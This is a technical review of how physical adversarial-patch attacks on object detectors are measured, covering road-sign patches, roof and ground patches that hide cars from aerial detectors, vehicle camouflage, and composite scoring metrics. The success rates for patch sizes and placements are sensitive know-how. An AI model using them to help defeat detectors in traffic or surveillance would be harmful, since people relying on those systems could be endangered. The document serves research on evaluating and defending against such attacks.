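REAP contains 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. Each sign comes with two transformations for the patch. The first uses four reference points on the sign to match the patch to its position and angle. The second matches the patch to the light:

rendered value = α × patch value + β

Here β is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and α is the 80th percentile minus the 20th. If a shaded sign has a 20th percentile of 0.2 and an 80th of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a black patch pixel becomes 0.2 and a white one 0.5, so the patch keeps 30% of its contrast.

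Hingun and colleagues checked the rendering against 44 pairs of photographs of signs with and without a printed patch. The rendered colours differed from the photographed ones by 0.11 (root mean square), or about 28 of 255 levels if the scale runs from 0 to 1. The check covered position and colour, so a detector could still respond differently to a rendered patch and a printed one.

The researchers attacked Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO with full access to each detector. They trained one patch for each type of sign to work on every sign of that type. An attack succeeds if the detector finds the sign without the patch but misses or mislabels it with the patch. The table gives the success rates for a version of the benchmark with 11 types of sign. It also gives rates for a simpler test, of a kind common in earlier work, in which one synthetic picture of each type of sign is pasted onto various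 backgrounds.

| Patch size | Faster R-CNN: synthetic, real signs | YOLOF: synthetic, real signs | DINO: synthetic, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73.1%, 39.2% | 88.6%, 38.9% | 56.9%, 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88.3%, 56.1% | 91.1%, 52.8% | 72.6%, 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6%, 82.0% | 100%, 86.1% | 96.4%, 83.5% |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that existing attacks fail on most images. The table supports this for the smallest patch. However, the middle patch fails on most signs only when the detector is DINO, and the largest succeeds on more than four signs in five. On a stop sign 36 inches wide, the three patches cover about 9%, 19% and 37% of the surface. Earlier studies that reported high success rates on stop signs used patches close to the largest size, so their results do not contradict the benchmark.

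The synthetic test overestimates the success rate in every case, by 13 to 50 percentage points. With the smallest patch, it also makes YOLOF look much more vulnerable than Faster R-CNN, although the two are equally vulnerable on real signs.

The synthetic test alone would also have hidden most of the benefit of a defence. Hingun and colleagues hardened each detector by training it on images with adversarial patches. The smallest patch succeeded on 73.4% of synthetic signs against both the hardened YOLOF and the undefended Faster R-CNN. On real signs, it succeeded on 12.7% against the hardened YOLOF and 39.2% against the undefended Faster R-CNN.

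Lighting accounts for part of the gap between the two tests. When the researchers left out the lighting adjustment, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. Another part may arise because the synthetic test uses the same picture of a sign to train and test the patch, whereas real signs of one type differ in wear, angle and how much of them is visible. A synthetic test with many pictures of each sign might therefore come closer to the realistic results.

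### Hiding cars from above

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested printed patches on real cars. They filmed a side street from a building's tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. One design was a sheet of 1.19 by 0.84 metres on the car's roof. The other was three printed strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 0.2 metres wide. Together, the strips have almost twice the area of the roof patch.

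Du and colleagues found AP and success rates hard to interpret for this purpose. They measured the objectness score instead, which is the confidence of the detector YOLOv3 that a box contains an object of any kind. In digital tests, they compared each car's score s in the clean image with its score s′ in the same image with a patch. The average objectness reduction rate (AORR) is the mean over all cars:

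AORR = mean of (s − s′) / s

A camera cannot film the same moment with and without a printed patch. For physical tests, they therefore divided one average by another to get the objectness score ratio (OSR) of a car:

OSR = mean score in frames with the patch / mean score in frames without it

A stronger attack has a higher AORR and a lower OSR. Both measures suit a patch trained to lower objectness, and they reflect a uniform fall in confidence, which does not change AP. OSR also gives a separate result for each car, which is useful in a trial with only three cars.

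The next table shows the average reduction in score. For the physical tests, the reduction is 1 − OSR, and the range covers different cars, lighting and movement.

| Scene and patch | Random pattern, digital | Trained patch, digital | Trained patch, physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | 29% | 71% | 66% to 80% |
| Side street, around the car | 22% | 81% | 25% to 57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 51% | 88% | 25% to 79% |

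The roof patch worked about as well on the real side street as in the digital test. In the car park, the results varied widely between cars. The score fell by 79% for a blue car in the shade but by only 25% for a white car in the sun. Du and colleagues filmed each of the three cars in the car park in only one kind of light, so their results cannot separate the effect of paint from that of light. The blue car also had a lower score than the others before the attack.

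The physical trial did not include a printed random pattern. In the digital test, a random pattern alone halved the average score in the car park, so some of the physical effect there may come from covering the roof.

### When confidence falls but the car is still detected

A patch hides a car only if it lowers the car's score below the detector's threshold. Suppose a patch lowers one car's score from 0.95 to 0.57 and another's from 0.60 to 0.48. The first score falls by 40% and the second by 20%, but at a threshold of 0.5 only the second car disappears. Averaging the reductions also obscures how many cars are hidden. At the same threshold, AORR is 50% if every score falls from 0.9 to 0.45, which hides all the cars, and also if half of the scores fall to zero and the others do not change, which hides half of the cars.

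The white car in the car park, with an OSR of 0.746, shows that this matters in practice. If its score without a patch was about 0.9, its average score with the patch was about 0.67, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still have found the car in many frames.

Du and colleagues therefore add a third measure, the normalised detection rate (NDR). NDR is the share of frames in which the detector finds the car when the patch is present, divided by the share when the patch is absent. If the shares are 30% and 90%, NDR is 0.33. Because NDR depends on the threshold, they plot it over a range of thresholds. An operator can then read off the result for the threshold in use, which neither AORR nor OSR allows.

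### A reversal between digital and physical tests

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (June 2026), Woo and Lee repeated the digital experiment, adding mAP as a metric. They conclude that strips around the car work best in digital tests, that roof patches work best in physical tests, and that training patches with simulated rain, snow and fog does not help. The table gives their results on side-street images without simulated weather, for which the clean mAP was 56.2.

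| Patch | Trained with weather | AORR | Remaining mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | no | 72.6% | 6.0 |
| On the roof | yes | 53.8% | 4.1 |
| Around the car | no | 85.5% | 7.5 |
| Around the car | yes | 79.4% | 4.9 |
| On both sides of the car | no | 67.4% | 10.9 |
| On both sides of the car | yes | 66.5% | 5.5 |
| Random pattern on the roof | – | 29.1% | 20.0 |
| Random pattern around the car | – | 20.7% | 27.3 |

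Both conclusions depend on using AORR as the metric. By mAP, the roof patch beats the strips in the digital test too, so the best layout is the same in the digital and physical tests. Training with weather also gives a lower mAP for all three layouts. Woo and Lee describe the two metrics as consistent, but the metrics agree only on the large difference between trained and random patterns. One possible reason for the disagreement is that mAP also falls when boxes fit badly or false boxes appear, neither of which affects AORR.

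The two metrics sometimes agree. In the 2021 experiments, the strips outperformed the roof patch on both AP and AORR, and training with weather weakened the patches on both. The effect of weather training may therefore vary between training runs, and several runs per setting would show by how much.

mAP also gives a different picture of how much the pattern matters. On the roof, a random pattern lowers the objectness score by only 29%, but it causes 36 of the 50 points of mAP that the patch trained without weather takes away.

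The OSR values and frame totals in the 2026 paper are identical to those of Du and colleagues, whom the table's caption cites, so the paper does not add a second physical trial. The physical comparison between the two layouts still comes from only two cars, both parked in the sun. OSR was 0.251 with the roof patch and 0.429 with the strips for the grey car, and 0.285 and 0.748 for the white one.

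Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch works better in practice because it moves with the car and stays in view, whereas the strips' effect depends on their exact position relative to the car. This is plausible, but shifting the strips slightly in the digital images would be an easy way to check it.

### Six qualities in one score

A patch can also be impractical because it is expensive, awkward to install or embarrassing to wear. *Physical Adversarial Attack Meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) is a survey whose latest version (November 2024) covers 86 attacks. It combines six qualities into one score, the hexagonal indicator of Physical Adversarial Attack (hiPAA). Each quality gets a score between 0 and 1, and hiPAA is the weighted sum.

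| Quality | Weight | How Wei and colleagues score it |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.3 | Relative drop in accuracy, taken from each attack's own paper |
| Robustness | 0.2 | Number of six test variables that the paper considers, divided by six |
| Stealth (to people) | 0.2 | Ratings from 1 to 5 by 30 participants, divided by five |
| Aesthetics | 0.1 | The same kind of rating, for how acceptable the visible pattern looks |
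| Practicability | 0.1 | The same kind of rating, for how feasible the attack is |
| Economics | 0.1 | Cost given in the paper or estimated, with 1 for the cheapest |

The six test variables are detector, lighting, background, distance, viewing angle and rotation. The robustness score measures how broadly researchers tested an attack, so an attack that failed at most distances could get the same credit as one that worked at all of them.

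Wei and colleagues advise caution with their effectiveness scores because the original papers used different metrics and set-ups. The lens sticker of Zolfi and colleagues scores 0.42, which matches the 42.3% of stop signs missed in their physical test, while the relative drop in AP in their digital test was 45%. T-SEA scores 0.99, although it barely beat random noise on Faster R-CNN when measured by PASR.

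The highest hiPAA score for any attack on a detection task is 0.92, for small road markings that made a Tesla follow a false lane into oncoming traffic, but that attack targets lane detection rather than object detection. Among the 17 attacks on person detectors, AdvCaT, clothing with a camouflage-like pattern, scores highest at 0.89. An infrared attack called IAPatch is second at 0.77, and the printed square of Thys and colleagues scores 0.56.

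A weighted sum lets cheap and inconspicuous attacks score well even if they barely work. An ordinary T-shirt that scored zero for effectiveness and full marks on the other five variables would have a hiPAA of 0.70, higher than ten of the 17 attacks on person detectors. The 2020 competition instead multiplied effect by a score for how little of the image was altered, so an attack with no effect scored zero.

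### Changing one weight

Wei and colleagues give the six scores for seven attacks on vehicle detectors, including the aerial patches of Du and colleagues. The table shows the result of Wei and colleagues' formula for each attack. In the last column, the weight of effectiveness is 0.4 instead of 0.3, and the other five weights are proportionally smaller so that all six still add up to 1.

| Attack | Effectiveness | Robustness | Stealth | Aesthetics | Practicability | Economics | hiPAA | With the new weight |
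|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.704 | 0.695 |
| FCA | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.686 | 0.697 |
| CAC | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.681 | 0.718 |
| DAS | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.614 | 0.606 |
| Du and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.575 | 0.599 |
| AdvLight | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.549 | 0.589 |
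| CAMOU | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.461 | 0.441 |

The new weight reverses the order of the top three attacks, all of which cover the vehicle with a pattern. CAC overtakes DTA once the weight given to effectiveness exceeds 0.35. The bottom four places do not change.

Even with the original weights, the top three are too close to rank. Their stealth, aesthetics and practicability scores are all multiples of 0.2, so Wei and colleagues appear to have rounded them to whole rating steps. Rounding can move each score by up to 0.1 and therefore the total by up to 0.04, which is more than the 0.023 gap between first and third place.

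AdvCaT's lead among attacks on people is much safer. It stays first even if robustness, one of its main advantages over IAPatch, gets no weight. IAPatch would overtake it only if stealth made up more than half of the total.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that no fixed set of weights suits every purpose, and suggest adapting them to the scenario. A laboratory might care mostly about effectiveness, while a security team might worry more about cheap attacks that nobody notices. They publish the six scores, so readers can apply their own weights.

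### What a physical trial should report

No choice of weights can make up for missing details about the underlying trials. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, explain that a patch first loses accuracy in the printer, which cannot reproduce every colour, and then again through light, shadow, rotation and partial covering. They name a uniform criterion for physical tests as an open problem. Wei and colleagues want researchers to disclose how they made the patch and under what conditions they filmed it, ideally in a standard template. Comparing two trials requires at least the following:

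- **Distance**, along with the camera and lens or the object's size in pixels. A patch 1.19 metres wide at 60 metres looks only as large as one 0.79 metres wide at 40 metres.
- **Angle** between the camera and the patch, because a flat patch looks narrower from the side.
- **Light**, such as sun or shade, for each recording separately.
- **Printed size and material**, with the size of the object. The smallest patch in REAP covers about 21% of a 24-inch stop sign but only 5% of a 48-inch one.
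- **Frames counted**, for each object and condition, with the frame rate and the rule for leaving frames out.
- **Control footage** of the same object under the same conditions, once without a patch and once with a plain or random print of the same size.

The detector's confidence threshold belongs on the list too, because a success rate or NDR has no clear meaning without it.

Du and colleagues report more details of their physical trials than many studies do, including the camera heights, the printed sizes, the weight of the paper and whether each car stood in the sun. They also give the number of frames, which for the car park was 1,084 with patches and 1,042 without. But at 25 frames per second, 1,084 frames are only 43 seconds of video. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the effective sample is closer to three cars than to a thousand independent tests.

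The side-street footage has 4,699 frames with patches but only 526 without, or about 21 seconds. The results cover parked and moving cars in sun and shade, but the paper does not say how the clean frames divide among these conditions. A mismatch between the clean and patched frames could distort the OSR. Suppose a car without a patch scores 0.9 in the sun and 0.6 in the shade, and the same car with a patch scores 0.3 in the shade. The OSR is 0.50 when the clean footage is also from the shade, but 0.33 when it is from the sun, because the ratio then includes the effect of the shade as well as that of the patch.

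## One set of results ranked by several composite scores

Changing one weight reordered the vehicle attacks that Wei and colleagues scored, but the figures for those attacks came from separate experiments. A composite score is easier to test on a single experiment in which only the attack's settings vary. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, from June 2026, introduces an attack called PatchBandit and reports such an experiment. For each setting, it gives the success rate and two measures that an attacker would want to keep low.

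### Three settings and two costs

PatchBandit is a black-box attack. In each query, it submits an altered image to the detector and receives only the confidences in the output. It uses these to choose a position for the patch and to estimate which pixel changes lower the detector's confidence in the target. It enlarges the patch only when progress stalls.

The attack succeeds if it suppresses the target object in the plain patched image. Many patch studies average a patch's effect over random rotations, shifts and lighting changes. The PatchBandit paper also checks this, but an attack must still succeed on the plain image to count.

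The paper combines the two costs into a joint cost, J, for which lower is better:

J = median number of queries × median altered fraction of the image

To test whether growing the patch is worthwhile, the researchers also ran the attack with patches fixed at 160 by 160 and 80 by 80 pixels. These are the results on YOLOv5.

| Setting | Success rate | Altered fraction of the image | Queries | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
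| Adaptive | 77.5% | 8.32% | 49 | 4.08 |
| Fixed-160 | 71.1% | 14.79% | 6 | 0.89 |
| Fixed-80 | 48.2% | 3.70% | 20 | 0.74 |

The areas are consistent with an image of 416 by 416 pixels, in which the median adaptive patch would be 120 pixels wide. The adaptive patch hides the most objects, fixed-160 needs the fewest queries and fixed-80 alters the smallest area.

### A different winner for each score

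The next table gives several simple scores for the same three settings. The last two scores subtract 5 or 8 percentage points from the success rate for each percent of the image altered.

| Score | Adaptive | Fixed-160 | Fixed-80 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 77.5 | 71.1 | 48.2 | Adaptive |
| Success per percent of the image | 9.3 | 4.8 | 13.0 | Fixed-80 |
| J (lower is better) | 4.08 | 0.89 | 0.74 | Fixed-80 |
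| J divided by success (lower is better) | 5.26 | 1.25 | 1.54 | Fixed-160 |
| Success − 5 × area | 35.9 | −2.9 | 29.7 | Adaptive |
| Success − 8 × area | 10.9 | −47.2 | 18.6 | Fixed-80 |

Fixed-80 narrowly ranks first on J. Its patch has a quarter of the area of fixed-160's, so its 20 queries count the same on J as 5 with the larger patch. Fixed-160 needed 6 queries and would have tied with 5.

The ranking also changes with the detector. On YOLOS, a transformer-based detector, the adaptive patch has a success rate of 59.1% and needs 290 queries, fixed-160 reaches 55.4% with 35 queries, and fixed-80 reaches 36.0% with 200. Fixed-160 therefore has the lowest J (5.18, against 7.40 for fixed-80 and 24.09 for the adaptive patch), but fixed-80 still has the highest success per unit of area.

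On Faster R-CNN, the adaptive patch ranks first on every score in the table. It hides 89.7% of the targets while covering a median of 0.92% of the image, and its J is 0.074. The fixed patches hide fewer targets, cover more of the image and have a J of 0.74 (fixed-160) and 0.185 (fixed-80). The attack with the best J is therefore different on each of the three detectors.

Even on Faster R-CNN, a score that left out area could rank another setting first. The adaptive patch needs 8 queries and the fixed patches need 5 each. Success per query is 11.2 percentage points for the adaptive patch, 13.2 for fixed-80 and 15.9 for fixed-160.

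### Query counts that do not match

Some of the J values in the paper's larger table do not equal the product of the queries and area listed beside them. For a variant of PatchBandit designed to be less conspicuous, the table lists a median of 1,035 queries and 8.32% of the image altered on YOLOv5. Their product is 86.1, but the printed J is 6.37. On YOLOS, the printed J of 24.7 does match the product of 297 queries and the same area.

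The mismatch on Faster R-CNN is large enough to change the variant's ranking. Its printed J of 0.098 is lower than that of either fixed patch, but the 188 queries and 0.92% of the image in the same row would give a J of 1.73, which is higher than both.

The standard adaptive attack has a similar discrepancy. The comparison of patch sizes gives it a median of 49 queries on YOLOv5, while a discussion of its settings gives 1,079 for the same success rate and area. The two figures may be counts of different things, for example queries up to the first success and all queries made. With 1,079 queries, J on YOLOv5 would be about 90 instead of 4. The adaptive patch ranks last by J either way, but comparing its J with another attack's requires knowing which count to use.

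### AP drop per altered area

Dividing effect by area is the most obvious way to measure efficiency, and one published metric does this with average precision. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *A Local Adversarial Attack with a Maximum Aggregated Region Sparseness Strategy*, repaint parts of a simulated car so that detectors miss it from many angles. The car is a mesh of 6,466 small flat faces. Their attack efficiency (AE) is:

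AE = AP drop / share of faces changed

Both quantities are fractions, so an AE of 2 means that AP falls by 2 points for each percent of the faces altered. The share of faces equals the share of the surface only if all the faces are the same size. The share also includes faces on the far side of the car, which the camera cannot see.

MARS, the method Zhao, Lv and colleagues propose, searches for the compact group of faces that most affects the detector. They varied the size of this group and got the following results on YOLOv3, whose clean AP was 98.3.

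| Faces changed | Share of all faces | AP under attack | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.7% | 59.7 | 4.99 |
| 1,000 | 15.5% | 29.9 | 4.42 |
| 1,500 | 23.2% | 21.6 | 3.31 |
| 2,000 | 30.9% | 17.4 | 2.62 |
| 3,000 | 46.4% | 14.8 | 1.80 |
| 4,000 | 61.9% | 14.2 | 1.36 |
| 5,000 | 77.3% | 12.9 | 1.10 |
| 6,466 | 100% | 7.2 | 0.91 |

AE ranks the eight attacks in exactly the reverse order of their damage. The attack with the highest AE leaves an AP of almost 60, and the one with the lowest leaves 7. A still smaller attack could score even higher: if it changed 1% of the faces and lowered AP by 6 points, its AE would be 6, although the detector would still have an AP of 92.

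The ratio of accuracy lost to area altered is highest for the smallest attack in the test whenever the first part of the altered area does the most damage and each further part does less. When damage grows slowly at first and then faster, as with the lens sticker of Zolfi and colleagues, the ratio peaks at a medium size.

The ratio also determines the paper's main result. Zhao, Lv and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 2,000 faces with repainting the whole car, on six detectors. The next table gives averages calculated from their AP values. (The paper's own table of efficiencies for the edge, centre and random regions does not follow from those values, and in several places it seems to repeat the AP instead.)

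| Region | Faces changed | Average AP drop | Average AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole car | 6,466 | 73.8 | 0.74 |
| MARS | 2,000 | 53.3 | 1.72 |
| Centre, chosen by hand | 2,000 | 35.6 | 1.15 |
| Random | 2,000 | 13.5 | 0.44 |
| Edges, chosen by hand | 2,000 | 9.9 | 0.32 |

The paper reports that MARS improves efficiency by 134% over the whole-car attack, but the whole-car attack lowers AP more on every detector. The whole-car attack changes all the faces, so its AE equals its AP drop and cannot exceed 1. An attack on 2,000 faces can reach the same AE with 31% of that AP drop. On YOLOv5l, for example, MARS lowers AP by 18.8 points and the whole-car attack by 53.2, but MARS has the higher AE (0.61 against 0.53).

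The comparison with the centre region is more informative, because both attacks change 2,000 faces. MARS lowers AP by 50% more on average. AP drop and AE give the same ranking when the areas are equal, so the ratio is needed only when the areas differ, but it is also most misleading in those cases.

AE also includes the effect of simply covering the region. When the researchers painted the region MARS had chosen with a fixed camouflage instead of an optimised one, AP fell by 8.4 points on YOLOv3, about a tenth of the total effect on that detector, and by 12.2 points on YOLOv5l, almost two-thirds of the total effect there.

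Reporting an attack's effect separately from how much it changes the image avoids these problems. *Fast Local Attack* (2020) gives the relative drop in mAP, the share of changed pixels and the L2 norm as three figures. (It calls the relative drop the "attack success ratio", which adds another meaning to the abbreviation ASR.) Readers who want a ratio can calculate it from these figures, which they could not recover if the paper gave only the ratio.

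### When one cost pays for another

J multiplies the number of queries by the share of the image covered, so a very low value of one can offset a very high value of the other. A patch that covered the entire image and worked on the first query would have a J of 1 × 100% = 1.00. That is about a quarter of the adaptive patch's J on YOLOv5, although such a patch would be useless to almost any attacker.

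J does not include success, so a single query with a one-pixel patch would have a J close to zero even if it hid nothing. Dividing J by the success rate excludes this case, because the result is infinite when success is zero, but it still gives weak attacks an advantage. If an attack hid only 1% of the objects with one query and 0.1% of the image, J divided by success would be 0.1, far below the 1.25 of fixed-160.

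Using medians also hides how many queries the harder images need, since almost half of the images could each need thousands without changing the median. An image that is hard to attack probably needs both more queries and a larger patch, so J penalises the same difficulty twice. The European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining statistics into scores such as those used to rank countries, warns about this kind of double counting when two indicators are closely correlated.

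Products work better when they combine an attack's strengths instead of its drawbacks. Suppose a score multiplies effect by stealth (how hard the attack is for people to notice), each on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25. An attack that scores 0.1 on effect and 0.9 on stealth gets 0.09, and even perfect stealth could raise it only to 0.10. A simple average would give both attacks 0.5. High stealth can still offset a weak effect in the product, but less easily when the effect is very small.

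Multiplying two averages can also give the wrong result. Suppose an attack hides the object in 60% of images and a detection program fails to flag 50% of all the images. The product is 30%, but the attack could both succeed and go unflagged in anywhere from 10% to 50% of images, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

*Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* (2026) avoids this by counting the two outcomes together for each example. It studies attacks on event cameras, which record brightness changes at each pixel instead of complete frames. Its undetected attack success rate is the share of originally correct examples on which the attack succeeds and the defence does not respond. The paper fixes the defence's false alarm rate on clean data beforehand, because a defence that flags everything would otherwise look perfect.

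### Putting a price on area

A weighted sum requires a price. For PatchBandit, the score is:

score = success rate − λ × altered fraction of the image

Here λ is the number of percentage points of success deducted for each percent of the image altered. On YOLOv5, the adaptive patch hides 29.3 percentage points more of the objects than fixed-80 but alters 4.62 percentage points more of the image. The two settings therefore tie at λ = 29.3 / 4.62, or about 6.3, and the adaptive patch scores higher only when λ is below that value. On YOLOS, they tie at λ = 5.0.

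If the area penalty is above about 13, even fixed-80 has a negative score on YOLOv5, so an attack that changed nothing would rank first. Fixed-160 cannot rank first at any area penalty, because the adaptive patch hides more objects with less area. It could do so only if the score also penalized queries. With no area penalty, fixed-160 would overtake the adaptive patch once the penalty per query exceeded 0.15 percentage points of success.

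Measuring the detector cannot determine these weights. According to the handbook, weights are value judgements whichever technique produces them, and equal weights are a choice too. People usually think of a weight as a measure of importance, but in a sum or a product it also sets how much of one quality makes up for a loss in another, as λ does here.

Some scores obscure the trade-off between measures by rescaling each one from 0 for the worst attack in the test to 1 for the best. With equal weights for success and area, the settings on YOLOv5 score 0.79 (adaptive), 0.50 (fixed-80) and 0.39 (fixed-160). Now suppose someone adds a patch that covers 60% of the image and hides 80% of the objects.

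| Setting | Score among three | Score among four |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Fixed-80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed-160 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Invented huge patch | – | 0.50 |

Adding the huge patch moves fixed-160 ahead of fixed-80, although neither of their results has changed. The patch widens the scale for area, so the difference between 3.70% and 14.79% becomes small on that scale. If the endpoints of the scale were fixed before the test, the order of two attacks would not depend on which other attacks were included.

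### Limits instead of prices

A limit on area removes the need to choose a weight for each additional percent, but somebody still has to choose the limit. If the limit applies to each PatchBandit setting's median area, fixed-80 ranks first on YOLOv5 with a limit of 8% of the image, and the adaptive patch ranks first with a limit of 9%. All three settings would score zero under the 2020 competition's limit of 2%. With a limit of 10 queries and no limit on area, fixed-160 would rank first.

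Once a patch is under the area limit, making it smaller doesn't improve the score unless the score also includes a bonus for area. Under a limit of 15%, a patch covering 14% would score the same as one covering 1% if their success rates were equal. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* partly makes up for this by reporting the average area as well as the success rate under its limit.

Limits are appropriate for requirements that better results on other measures cannot offset. If an online service blocks an account after 20 queries, a 49-query attack is not feasible, however small an area it alters. When researchers choose a limit without such a requirement, results at several limits are more useful than results at one.

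### Attacks that no other attack beats

Researchers can also compare attacks without weighting the measures against each other or setting a limit on any of them. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) explains the standard method. One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The attacks that no other attack dominates form the Pareto front.

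The adaptive patch dominates fixed-160 on success and area on YOLOv5. The adaptive patch and fixed-80 both remain on the frontier, because the adaptive patch hides more objects and fixed-80 alters less of the image. On Faster R-CNN, the adaptive patch dominates both fixed sizes, so it ranks first however heavily a score penalizes area.

Dominance can also settle the choice of settings within an attack. With a shorter wait before PatchBandit enlarged its patch, the median number of queries on YOLOv5 fell from 1,079 to 529. The success rate hardly changed (77.5% and 77.7%), and the median area stayed at 8.32%. On these figures, the shorter wait is better however much weight a score gives to queries. Another shortcut lowered the median only to 903 queries and reduced the success rate to 69.8%, so it is worse than the shorter wait on both measures.

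Adding a measure tends to leave more attacks on the frontier. With queries included, none of the three patch sizes dominates another on either YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN. But even with many measures, a frontier can rule out some attacks. Among the seven vehicle attacks for which Wei and colleagues give six scores, DTA dominates DAS, and CAC dominates both AdvLight and CAMOU. No change of weights could rank DAS, AdvLight or CAMOU above the attack that dominates it. The aerial patches of Du and colleagues rank below DAS by the weighted sum, but no other attack dominates them.

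When a weighted sum gives every measure some weight, the attack that ranks first is always on the frontier, but some attacks on the frontier may not rank first under any weights. All eight sizes of the MARS attack are on the frontier on YOLOv3, because each larger size leaves a lower AP. If altering 1% of the faces counts as much as 2 AP points, the 1,000-face attack ranks first. At 1 point, the 1,500-face attack ranks first, and at 0.1 points, the whole-car attack does. The 4,000-face and 5,000-face attacks don't rank first under any weights.

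AP hardly falls between 3,000 and 5,000 faces, then drops further when the attack covers the whole car. As the penalty per face decreases, the attack with the best weighted sum therefore changes from the one on 3,000 faces to the one on all 6,466. Someone who can repaint at most 4,000 faces may still want the attack that the weighted sum never selects. *Trade-off between conservation of biological variation and batch effect removal*, a paper on genetic data from single cells, describes this limitation of weighted sums.

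The frontier also depends on the detector. On YOLOv5s, MARS leaves an AP of 33.7 with 2,000 faces, and between 37.4 and 42.6 with 3,000 to 5,000. The 2,000-face attack therefore dominates the three larger ones. This could be due to chance in the optimisation, or the larger patterns may be fitted more closely to YOLOv3, on which the researchers trained the attack.

Altering a smaller area can even reduce accuracy more than altering the whole surface. Zhao, Lv and colleagues combined MARS with two existing methods for designing the pattern, DAS and FCA, and averaged the results over five other detectors. With DAS, AP was 7.0 when the pattern covered only the MARS region and 10.5 when it covered the whole car. With FCA, it was 24.4 for the region and 10.1 for the whole car. Covering only the region is therefore better on both area and AP with DAS, but with FCA the choice depends on how heavily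 the score weights area.

The DAS result shows that a measured frontier is not necessarily the best an attacker could achieve. A whole-car pattern could copy the successful region and barely change the rest, so a perfect optimiser should do about as well with the whole car as with the region. *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* makes the related point that counting how many attacks in a fixed set succeed within each level of visible change does not give the attacker's true frontier, which requires optimising the attack again for every level. For PatchBandit, counting the adaptive patches that happen to cover less than 5% of the image would probably underestimate the success of an attack designed for that limit.

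*Butterfly Effect Attack* (2022) ranks candidate perturbations during the search by which ones dominate others, treating the L2 norm of the perturbation and the overlap between the detector's old and new boxes as separate objectives. The search produces a set of attacks, from faint and weak to strong and more visible, instead of a single best attack.

Emmerich and Deutz distinguish stating preferences before the search, as competition organisers must, from stating them after seeing the trade-offs. Researchers can leave the choice to their readers by publishing the undominated attacks and reporting each measure separately.
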